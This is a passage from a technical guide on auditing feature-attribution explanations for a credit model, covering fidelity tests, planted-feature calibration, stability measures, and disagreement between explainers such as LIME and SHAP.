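MCal is less promising for the credit example. The lender's model has a single log-odds score, so at any one removal rate MCal can only multiply that score by one constant and add another. If the multiplier is positive, two notices that each name two reasons stay in the same order on comprehensiveness, because both altered files receive the same correction. MCal could remove a general drift towards approval in files with missing entries, but not the 5-point error that affects only files with a delinquency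 and no inquiries. It is also fitted to recover the original prediction even when the missing entries were the real reason for that prediction, so it may hide part of a genuine effect. An auditor who uses MCal should therefore report the fidelity results with and without it.

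## Checking the fidelity tests on models whose reasoning is known

A fidelity score depends on the test as well as the explanation, so an auditor also needs to check the test. The auditor can do this by running it on a model whose reasoning is already known.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrow the terms reliability and validity from psychological testing. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Checking validity directly requires the true explanation, which nobody has for a complex model in use.

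According to Shanklin and colleagues, validation can settle a disagreement between two tests that share a specification and differ only in how they carry it out, for example in how they approximate an agreed set of comparisons. It cannot settle every disagreement, because the choice of specification depends on what the explanation claims.

### Planting a feature

Suppose the lender has used two versions of its application form, A and B, and the version is unrelated to repayment. The auditor copies the training data and adds cases that are marked as version B and labeled as defaults. A model trained on this data will probably learn to treat version B as a sign of default. To check this, the auditor changes A to B in files that the model approved and counts how many become denials. If most do, the model relies on the planted feature, and a good explainer should rank it highly for those files.

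The intervention is essential because a model may not use a pattern that is in its training data. Without the intervention, the auditor might mark an explanation as wrong for leaving out a feature that the model never used.

The intervention shows that the model uses the form version, but not what attribution it should receive. Suppose version B adds 6 points to the denied applicant's score, whatever else is in the file. Baseline Shapley, LIME, the gradient and Integrated Gradients all assign the form version 6 and rank it first. Now suppose version B adds 4 points only when there is also a delinquency. The form version's Shapley value is then 2, behind delinquency at 5 and inquiries at 2.5. A notice with two reasons would therefore omit it, even though changing the form version alone would lower the score by 4. The first planted effect is a better starting point, because nobody can excuse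 a failure by citing a different definition of importance.

### Shortcuts hidden in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed this approach into a protocol for text classifiers. They enlarged two sets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments by 20% each, adding copies of existing texts with invented words inserted to determine the label. In the simplest version, a single word decided the label. In another, a word counted only if a second word was also present, and in a third, the order of two words decided the label.

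The team checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The team also scattered some of the invented words through ordinary texts, without changing the labels, to make the words less unusual.

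The table gives the precision of several explainers on short film reviews. For a two-word shortcut, precision is the share of the explainer's top two words that belong to the shortcut. BERT is a transformer language model, and an LSTM is an older design that processes words in sequence.

| Explainer | Model | One word | Two words together | Two words in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
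| Size of the gradient | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient times input was perfect for the LSTM when one word decided the label, but on longer reviews its precision fell to 0.35 when two words had to occur together. The two-word shortcut has the same structure as the combination of short history and high utilisation in the credit model. An auditor who planted only a single decisive feature would not learn whether the explainer could handle that interaction.

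The models are now old and small, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the ranking of explainers is mainly of historical interest. The protocol, however, does not depend on the choice of model.

### Confirming a suspected fault and finding an unsuspected one

Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor with a new model usually does not know what might be wrong with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder problem with image models. (Adebayo also led the 2018 work on randomisation tests.)

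The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. The team added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They later added the same signal to images the model had not assigned to that class. If more than 85% of these images switched to that class, they called the model spurious. A model counted as normal only if fewer than 10% switched, for every signal and every class.

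They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for bone age:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model, tagged image: match with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| The same comparison for blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
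| Normal model, tagged image: match with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models, untagged image: match between their maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. The methods could confirm reliance on a visible tag, but not on blur. They also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, and the match was only slightly weaker than for a model that relied on the tag. An investigator who saw a highlighted tag could wrongly conclude that the model was at fault.

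The last row concerns an investigator who has only ordinary images. A high match means that the two models' heatmaps look alike, so nothing would alert the investigator. Guided Backpropagation clearly had this problem. The other three methods had weak matches, so their maps differed, but a person might not recognise the difference as a sign of a fault.

The team tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team told only some of them about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the study included TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names, and influence functions, which show the training images that most affected a prediction.

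| Median rating | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. Participants rejected the spurious model only when they had a warning and used TCAV, which requires the user to name the suspected concept. An attribution is therefore better evidence for a fault the auditor already suspects than for the absence of other faults.

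Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, questioned the similarity measure. On generated images of simple shapes, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 for matching a known signal, and an ideal heatmap scored 1.000. The measure can also give low scores, as it did for blur on the X-rays, but a high score is hard to interpret without a random heatmap for comparison.

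They proposed training a classifier to guess from an explanation whether the model behind it is spurious. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models, trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the other 60. Given heatmaps, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on images from the affected class that did not contain the signal.

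The heatmaps therefore contained information that people often could not see. But the classifier had learned from 140 labelled models, half of which had the fault it was meant to detect. An auditor with one model and no particular fault in mind has no such training set, so this result does not overturn the user study's findings.

### Evidence about the tests themselves

Tomsett and colleagues examined deletion curves and a correlation test on 10,000 small photographs. They asked whether each test ranked the explainers in the same order from one image to the next, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

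$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means a random order. The highest value was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as a minimum. An explainer with the best average score may therefore be a poor choice for the next image, or for one applicant's denial.

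Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average changed which explainer ranked first. An edge detector, which does not use the model, was among the best when the test removed the least relevant pixels first. The experiment covered only one model. The team presents it as a warning that such tests can fail and advises repeating the checks on one's own data.

Fidelity tests have similar problems on tabular data. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at the US bank Capital One checked the tests on a logistic regression, for which they could calculate the true contributions. They shuffled a growing share of the explanations between cases, as if more and more credit applicants received someone else's reasons. A valid test should give steadily worse scores as that share grows.

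Only one of the three tests gave steadily worse scores as the explanations got worse. It changed the features in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's overall performance fell. Scores from a second test, based on the shape of the whole set of explanations, barely changed until half of the explanations were wrong. The third, PGI, adds noise to the top-ranked features and measures how far the prediction moves, and its scores did not worsen steadily. Because the successful test measures performance over many cases, it can validate an explainer but is little help in checking the explanation of a single denial.

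PGI also depended heavily on its settings. On a dataset of spam emails, the reference that gave Integrated Gradients its best score depended on how many features the test changed. One kind was best for up to 11 features, another for 12 to 41, and a third for more than 41. Under one type of noise, random explanations scored better than Integrated Gradients using a reference made of median values. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) found a similar dependence in image tests. Changing the colour used for missing pixels sometimes reduced the agreement between two sets of scores to below 0.2, although agreement for one test, Selectivity, stayed above 0.85.

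*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) gives a simple way to summarise such checks. The diagnosticity of a test $F$ is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v),$$

where $u \succ v$ means that $u$ really is more faithful than $v$. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), sufficiency and comprehensiveness had the highest diagnosticity, with random explanations as the less faithful ones.

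Doing better than random explanations is weak evidence of fidelity. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied fidelity tests to groups of models with almost equal accuracy. SHAP's rank correlation with the models' behaviour ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 on California house prices, but was about 0.3 on a harder dataset with 11 correlated chemical features. Both results are far above zero, the score for random attributions, but 0.3 would be weak support for the order of reasons in a denial notice.

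### What benchmark suites measure

Benchmark suites combine models, datasets and tests so researchers can compare explainers under the same conditions. *OpenXAI* (2022) supplies a trained logistic regression and neural network for each of its datasets, which include German credit records and US home equity loans. Some of its tests change inputs and measure the model's response, others measure stability, and six compare an attribution with a "ground truth".

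For the logistic regression, that truth is the list of coefficients. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients so, as expected, plain gradients scored perfectly on four of the six tests. But coefficients are the same for every applicant. In the second lender's model, delinquency has a coefficient of 3, yet it adds nothing to the score of an applicant with no delinquency. Barr and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by the applicant's value, which would give that applicant 0 for delinquency. Two benchmarks can therefore disagree about the correct explanation of even a simple model, because one uses the coefficients alone and the other multiplies them by the applicant's values.

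Rawal and colleagues add that these six tests don't account for how much the coefficients differ. The tests give the same attribution the same score whether a model's coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, because they compare only features, signs and ranks.

Quantus is a larger library of tests, but it does not supply a correct answer for the lender's model. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, count nine tests of fidelity in Quantus, four of robustness, three of complexity, three of formal properties and two based on randomisation. Six more check whether an image explanation highlights the expected region, which has no clear equivalent in a credit file. To use the Selectivity test on tables, Pereira and colleagues had to format each row as if it were an image.

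Their study, among the broadest recent comparisons for tabular data, applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, to models trained on 32 datasets. Explanation quality depended mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features, and more accurate models did not always get better explanations. A pass mark set on one lender's data may therefore be too strict or too lenient for another's.

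The study is less useful for deciding which explainer is right. One of its fidelity tests compares attributions with the effects of changing features, and feature ablation calculates almost the same effects. If the test and ablation both change one feature at a time and use the same replacement values, ablation gets a perfect correlation by construction.

The 2025 experiments with AXE covered only three datasets, but they provide stronger evidence about validity because Rawal and colleagues knew which protected characteristic decided each case. One of PGI's three failures was on a German credit model, where it scored explanations that named this characteristic at 0.032 and explanations that named an irrelevant feature at 0.148. The models were deceptive, so the results do not show how often PGI would fail on an ordinary credit model.

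Moustafa, in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, tried to build a benchmark for tabular data in which the correct explanations are known. The 2025 project generated about 4,000 datasets from known rules and selected 11 that ranged from easy to hard. For every case, the records show which of the 48 features determined the label. Moustafa then damaged the correct explanations by omitting features, adding false ones or changing their order, and confirmed that the fidelity score fell as the damage increased.

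That is good evidence that the score detects errors in a list of features. But the answer key describes how the data arose, and the benchmark does not include an intervention to confirm that the trained model uses the same features. If the model has learned a different rule, an explainer that describes that rule correctly will get a lower score.

### Does success on an easy model carry over?

The main objection to planted features is that they are too easy to find. An invented word that always determines the label stands out far more than one of several dozen related entries in a credit file. Bastings and colleagues found that a method's success did not reliably carry over even from one planted word to two, or from an LSTM to BERT. Tomsett and colleagues tried generating images by rule so they would know the correct heatmaps. They could do this only with very simple models, and the results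 did not match what they later found with more complex ones.

This is a good reason not to certify an explainer just because it passed, but a failure is still informative. If an explainer can't identify the form version when it adds 6 points to every affected file, an auditor has little reason to trust its account of smaller effects.

Even so, a method may fail a test because of its settings. When Bastings and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to BERT, its precision in identifying the one-word shortcut in short reviews was 0.29 with a reference of zeros and 0.79 with BERT's padding symbol. The first result rules out only that configuration, since another might work.

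An auditor can make the test model more like the lender's by planting features in the lender's own data and training the same type of model. The auditor can also reduce a planted feature's effect in stages, from 6 points to 3 and then to 1, and record when the explainer starts to miss it. This shows roughly how small an effect the explainer can detect, which is more useful than a single pass.

### A calibration procedure for auditors

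*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes fidelity tests that penalise missed features from those that penalise false positives. An auditor needs to measure both kinds of error, which requires models with and without a planted feature.

1. Fix the explainer, its reference, the fidelity test and the pass marks before seeing any results. For example, count a detection when the form version is among the top two reasons.
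2. Make two copies of the lender's training data. In one, version B always goes with default. In the other, it is just as common but unrelated to repayment.
3. Train at least 30 models on each copy, using the lender's usual methods and different random seeds.
4. Change A to B in approved files. Keep a planted model only if at least 85% become denials, and a clean model only if fewer than 10% do. These cut-offs follow Adebayo and colleagues, and the auditor can set stricter ones.
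5. Explain the same new version B files with every model. Record how often the explainer names the form version for planted models (the detection rate) and for clean models (the false-positive rate).
6. Repeat with weaker plants and with one that works only in combination with another feature. For the combination, decide in advance what the attribution should show.
7. Run the fidelity test on explanations that name the planted feature and on others that leave it out. Then shuffle a growing share of the explanations between applicants and check that the score worsens steadily. Include files with different problems, because swapping identical explanations changes nothing.
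8. Ask a colleague to plant a feature without saying which, or to plant nothing, and see whether the audit team notices.

The detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. Adding the form version to the four original facts makes five features, so a random ranking would put the form version in the top two 40% of the time. Suppose the explainer flags it in 90% of models with the planted fault and 20% of clean ones, and one deployed model in 20 has a fault of this kind. Among 1,000 deployed models, the explainer would flag 45 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 clean ones, so only 19% of the flags would be correct. The auditor should confirm each flag by changing the flagged feature in the files and rescoring them.

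The number of models matters more than the number of files, because explanations from one model tend to share its peculiarities. If none of 30 clean models produces a false positive, the true false-positive rate could still be close to 10% at the 95% confidence level. Training 60 small credit models is usually practical, but for a model that takes weeks to train, the auditor may have to use fewer runs and report a wider margin of error.

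## Testing whether the explanation is stable

An attribution can change even when the model stays the same, for example because the auditor reruns the explainer and gets different random neighbours, corrects one figure in the file by a percentage point, or switches from LIME to SHAP. Each of these causes needs its own test. Retraining can also change an attribution, but then the auditor is comparing two models.

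| Test on a fixed model | What the auditor changes | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The explainer's random seed | Top-$k$ overlap |
| Altered input | One or more entries in the file, slightly | Maximum sensitivity |
| Switched explainer | The method | Rank correlation, with top-$k$ overlap |

Top-$k$ overlap compares the $k$ largest attributions in two explanations. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of features, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses $|A \cap B|/k$, while *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) uses the Jaccard index, $|A \cap B|/|A \cup B|$. Two denial notices that share one of their two reasons score 0.5 on the first measure and 0.33 on the second, so auditors have to say which measure they used. With only four features, two randomly chosen pairs of reasons have an average overlap of 0.5 on the first measure,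 so a score of 0.5 would be no evidence of stability. With 20 features, the average overlap by chance is 0.1.

Rank correlation compares the whole order of the features and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It ignores the size of the attributions, so it suits comparisons between methods that use different scales.

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution $\phi$ among all files $y$ within a distance $r$ of the applicant's file $x$:

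$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(\phi; x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|.$$

Yeh and colleagues, who proposed this measure, estimate it by drawing random files within that distance. The draws can miss the worst file, so the estimate may be too low but never too high. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) also describes an averaged version, which is easier to estimate but can hide a single nearby file with completely different reasons.

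### Choosing the size of the change and the number of repeats

The distance $r$ should match differences that the auditor considers irrelevant. A card balance depends on the day the bank reports it, so a change of two percentage points in utilisation is reasonable. Changing a delinquency from "yes" to "no" is too large a change, because it describes a different applicant. The auditor also has to put the features on comparable scales, or a harmless change of $100 in income could outweigh changes in all the other features. Reporting results for several values of $r$ is best, because maximum sensitivity never falls as $r$ grows.

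When rerunning the explanation, the auditor should keep the lender's settings, including the number of neighbours, and change only the seed. If 50 reruns all name the same two reasons, the chance that another rerun would name different ones is below about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. With ten identical reruns, that chance is only known to be below 26%. Exact methods, such as the Shapley calculation for the credit model, don't need this test.

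### Why LIME changes between runs

LIME usually assigns a weight of $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$ to a neighbour with $m$ features switched off, where $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The software also penalises large coefficients, which pulls all coefficients towards zero.

Tan and colleagues trace LIME's instability to the combination of these two properties. At the default width for images, 0.25, a neighbour with one feature switched off has a weight of about $10^{-7}$. If the file has 20 features, a neighbour with half of them switched off has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. LIME draws neighbours without regard to distance, so for such a file only about two draws in 100,000 have at most one feature switched off. Nearly all the neighbours therefore have almost no weight, and the penalty dominates the fit. The coefficients end up close to zero, and their order depends on which neighbours the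 seed produced.

The test used 100 photographs, with ten seeds for each, and compared the top 20 image regions. At the default width, LIME's Jaccard index was only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 neighbours. Removing the distance weights made LIME more stable, and removing the penalty helped slightly.

A wider neighbourhood also makes LIME more stable, but it moves the coefficient for short history from 4 towards 2, as in the earlier credit calculations. The table uses all sixteen combinations, so it has no sampling noise, and it leaves out the penalty.

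| Width $\sigma$ | Weight of a neighbour with one feature switched off | Coefficient for short history |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 2.04 |

With a narrow neighbourhood, the explanation describes what happens when one feature of the applicant's file changes, while with a wide one it is close to an average over all combinations of features. An auditor who widens the neighbourhood until the reruns agree has therefore changed what the explanation describes.

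If the kernel width is too small, the explanation can be empty. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) explained a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1, almost all the weight was on the case itself, so every coefficient was zero, and that explanation would pass any rerun test. Changing the width from 0.75, the default for tabular data, to 100 reordered the features.

### What GLIME changes

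GLIME samples close neighbours more often. Its binomial version keeps each feature with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and gives every neighbour equal weight. With unlimited samples it would return the same answer as LIME, but it needs fewer samples to approach that answer. Tan and colleagues prove that a sample size growing with $d^5$ is enough for $d$ features, whereas their bound for LIME grows with $d^9\,2^{8d}$. Both bounds are sufficient sample sizes, and LIME may need far fewer samples in practice. In the experiments with photographs, GLIME was stable with 200 to 400 neighbours.

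However, the formula gives reason to doubt the narrowest setting. At a width of 0.25, it would switch a given feature off only about once in nine million draws, so almost all of 400 neighbours would be exact copies of the original case. An explanation fitted to them would be stable because the neighbours barely vary. An auditor should count the distinct neighbours before accepting a good stability result.

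Another version adds normally distributed noise to the input's values. It also became stable with 200 to 400 neighbours. It doesn't need a reference, which is an advantage if the claim is about small changes to a file, but not for a US denial notice, which needs a reference. Adding noise also makes little sense for yes-or-no entries.

### Perfectly stable and completely wrong

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ask how far down a ranking the order can be trusted. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 cases and treated a feature's 50 attributions as a distribution. The distance between the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features is

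$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)},$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all at least a set distance apart. The researchers used a threshold of 0.9. Fewer runs usually gave similar results, although five runs exaggerated the distances on one dataset.

Suppose an explainer estimates the denied applicant's Shapley values by sampling, and its estimates average 3 for delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries, and 2 each for history and utilisation, all with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the estimates are normally distributed, the distance between the distributions for delinquency and inquiries is 0.99, and so is the distance between inquiries and whichever feature comes third. The distributions for history and utilisation overlap almost completely, so $k$ is 3, although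 chance decides which of the two takes third place. Conti and colleagues' group version, which compares every selected feature with every omitted one, would accept only the top two. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.2, the distance between delinquency and inquiries falls to 0.88 and $k$ falls to 1.

An explainer that returns 1, 2, 3 and 4 for every applicant, whatever the model does, gets the highest possible stability score. Its numbers never vary, so all the distances are 1 and $k$ is 4. Conti and colleagues note that a completely unfaithful method can therefore be perfectly stable. A faithful method can also be unstable, since the sampling explainer has the correct averages but can't separate two features that are truly tied. In their experiments, SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, and it barely varied on two of the four datasets. This is a reason to expect SHAP's order to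 be repeatable, but it doesn't show that the order describes the model accurately.

Maximum sensitivity has the same weakness. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation gets the best possible result, zero.

### A cut-off in the credit model

Suppose the lender sets the threshold for "high" utilisation at 80% of available credit, and the model counts utilisation only above that level. Two applicants each have a delinquency, recent inquiries and a short history, but one uses 79% of their available credit and the other 81%. The lender again declines anyone who scores 7 or more.

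| | Utilisation of 79% | Utilisation of 81% |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Decision | Approved | Denied |
| Shapley values for history and utilisation | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Smoothed attributions for history and utilisation | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Fall in the score when the auditor replaces both | 0 | 4 |
| Fall predicted by the smoothed attributions | 2 | 2 |

A smoothed explainer averages the attributions of many similar files. If half of those files are on each side of the cut-off, it reports 1 for history and 1 for utilisation for both applicants. Its maximum sensitivity between these two files is 0, compared with $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$ for the Shapley values, so it is much more stable. But it is wrong about both applicants. It attributes 1 to the approved applicant's utilisation, which added nothing to the score, and it understates by half what history and utilisation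 added for the denied applicant. The Shapley values are less stable but accurate, because the model treats the two applicants differently.

### When smoothing helps

Smoothing can make explanations more stable without reducing their fidelity. Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad's method, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the input, to several explainers on three image datasets. Infidelity fell or stayed level in every comparison. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, maximum sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For Guided Backpropagation on ImageNet photographs, maximum sensitivity fell from 1.09 to 0.41 and infidelity stayed at 0.15.

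They also proved when to expect this. If $\phi_{\text{smooth}}$ is the smoothed explanation, then

$$\text{INFD}(\phi_{\text{smooth}}) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \bigl(\text{average infidelity of the nearby explanations}\bigr).$$

$C_1$ is small if the model responds similarly to the test's edits across the neighbourhood, while the explanations vary a lot. $C_2$ is small if the errors of nearby explanations have opposite signs and cancel. The bound is useful only if $C_1$ is below one quarter, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

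The ripple added earlier to the credit score meets these conditions. It barely changes the score but makes the gradient for utilisation vary between −6 and 14. Averaging the gradient over a few percentage points of utilisation cancels these errors and gives about 4, which is how far the score falls when the auditor removes utilisation. The smoothed explanation is therefore both more stable and more accurate for that test.

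The cut-off violates them. If the test replaces history and utilisation together, the score stays the same on one side of the cut-off and falls by 4 on the other. The model's response varies as much as the explanations do, so $C_1$ is 1. The Shapley values also make no errors on this test, so smoothing cannot improve their result.

Other studies have found both outcomes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* cites work in which averaging explanations over a region drastically reduced fidelity. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) studies a common type of neural network that has sharp transitions and sometimes relies on individual pixels. Methods that smooth such a network's explanations in effect describe a smoother substitute model, and the paper measures the resulting "explanation gap".

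Some fidelity tests can hide the fidelity lost by smoothing. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) smoothed attributions by approximating their median under noise. This slightly lowered some methods' scores on ordinary fidelity tests, but raised them significantly on tests that also averaged over noise. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real tension is between fidelity at one point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. In the cut-off example, the average fall on the two sides is 2, exactly what the smoothed attributions predict. A validator who wants a summary of the model around 80% utilisation could reasonably accept the smoothed attributions, but an applicant at 81% needs to know about the fall of 4.

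### Certifying that the decision survives

Some researchers use "stability" for a different property. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep only the features an explanation selects and ask whether adding a few others back would change the prediction. In one of their examples, the model labels a photograph as a sea turtle. The regions LIME selects are enough to keep that label, but adding three more changes it to "coral reef".

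Let $\alpha$ be the selected features and $\alpha'$ a larger set with up to $r$ more, chosen at random with every such set equally likely. The soft stability rate is

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha'}\bigl[\text{the prediction from } \alpha' \text{ is the same as from } \alpha\bigr].$$

The auditor estimates $\tau_r$ by sampling $N$ sets and counting how often the prediction stays the same. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate if

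$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

That requires 738 samples for a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, however many features the model has. A smaller test needs 59 samples. If none of them changes the prediction, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all such additions would change it.

The original credit model is small enough to check every set. Features outside the set take the reference's values.

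| Features kept | Score | Decision | $\tau_1$ | $\tau_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | Approve | 1 | 0.75 |
| Short history and high utilisation | 4 | Approve | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Delinquency, short history and high utilisation | 7 | Deny | 1 | No second feature to add |

The first row would receive a perfect certificate for one added feature, but the certified decision would be an approval, and the lender denied this applicant. The definition compares predictions from two partial files, so the auditor must also check that the selected features reproduce the actual decision. The notice in the last row passes both checks.

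The certificate does not guarantee that the attributions would stay the same if the auditor reran the explainer or altered the file. It also relies on partial files, which may be unlike any real applicant's. Its main advantage is that it works on the lender's unmodified model. An earlier method certified only a smoothed version of the model, which averages predictions over randomly masked inputs, and strong smoothing reduced its accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing often improved the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, but an auditor who applied it would be certifying a modified model.

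### The disagreement problem

In a 2022 study, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms and named the conflict between explainers the "disagreement problem". Of the 25, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees judged disagreement by the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought attribution values were not comparable between methods.

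The researchers then compared six explainers on four datasets. Explainers disagreed more on German credit records, which have 20 features, than on COMPAS records, which have seven. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to that for logistic regression, or stronger. Some pairs agreed consistently, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad on tabular data. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had an average rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored image regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

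Practitioners had no good way to resolve these conflicts. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, they either described an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to two main sources: how explainers treat interactions and how they treat correlated features. In the credit model, the interaction alone is enough to cause disagreement. The model's Shapley values and gradient have a rank correlation of −0.78, and their top two features do not overlap. *GRANITE* divides the data into regions where these effects are small. Among people with high utilisation, for example, a short history always adds 4 points, and the explainers agree as long as the reference also has high utilisation.

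*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) adds that the same explainer can give conflicting explanations when its settings change. Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that disagreement between explainers tells us about the model only if they use the same reference, definition of a missing feature, path and perturbations. Before comparing LIME with SHAP, an auditor should match as many of these as the two methods have in common.

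Some disagreement does come from faults in the explainers. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained language models on strings of words and punctuation with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so the explanations should not have consistently ranked any word, punctuation mark or position above the others. In one model, however, plain gradients gave much higher importance scores to the start of the text, and Integrated Gradients scored full stops higher than commas. The explainer that differed most from the others was also the most biased. An outlier therefore deserves extra scrutiny, although two models are too few to make this a rule.

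Agreement between explanation methods is only modest evidence of fidelity. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP: Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP, which is designed for decision trees. It treats agreement among the three as stronger evidence, though not proof, that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique. But both versions of SHAP aim to calculate Shapley values, so their results are hardly independent. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately, since *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement a setting they can control in training.

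Anyone reporting a stability result should also name the explainer used. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured the overlap between chest X-ray heatmaps produced before and after the last stage of training. The InceptionV3 network looked more stable than DenseNet201 with the explainer LayerCAM (overlaps of 0.78 and 0.70) but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.64 and 0.69), so a company could report only the explainer that makes its model look stable.

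### Is it the explainer or the model?

A single stability score can mix the model's behaviour with noise from the explainer. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a model's SHAP values were across texts with the same label, and also tried paraphrases. They use the score as a sign of consistent model behaviour, but acknowledge that it includes explainer noise. Explanations for cases with the same label may also differ for good reason. A lender can deny one applicant for a delinquency and another for high credit utilisation without being inconsistent.

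An auditor can separate the causes by working in this order:

1. Rerun the explainer on the unchanged file. Any variation comes from the explainer. Increase the number of neighbours until the variation is small, or use an exact method.
2. Explain the altered file, also with several seeds. Check that the attributions have changed by more than they did between reruns.
3. Make the same edits to both files and rescore them. For the applicants with 79% and 81% utilisation, this means replacing history and utilisation, separately and together.
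4. Compare the change in the attributions with the change in the model's response.

| Attributions after a small change to the file | Model's response to the same edits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Changes to match | The model really treats the two files differently |
| Change | Stays the same | The explainer is unstable, or it describes changes much smaller than the edits |
| Stay the same | Changes | The explainer hides a real change |
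| Stay the same | Stays the same | No sign of instability for these edits |

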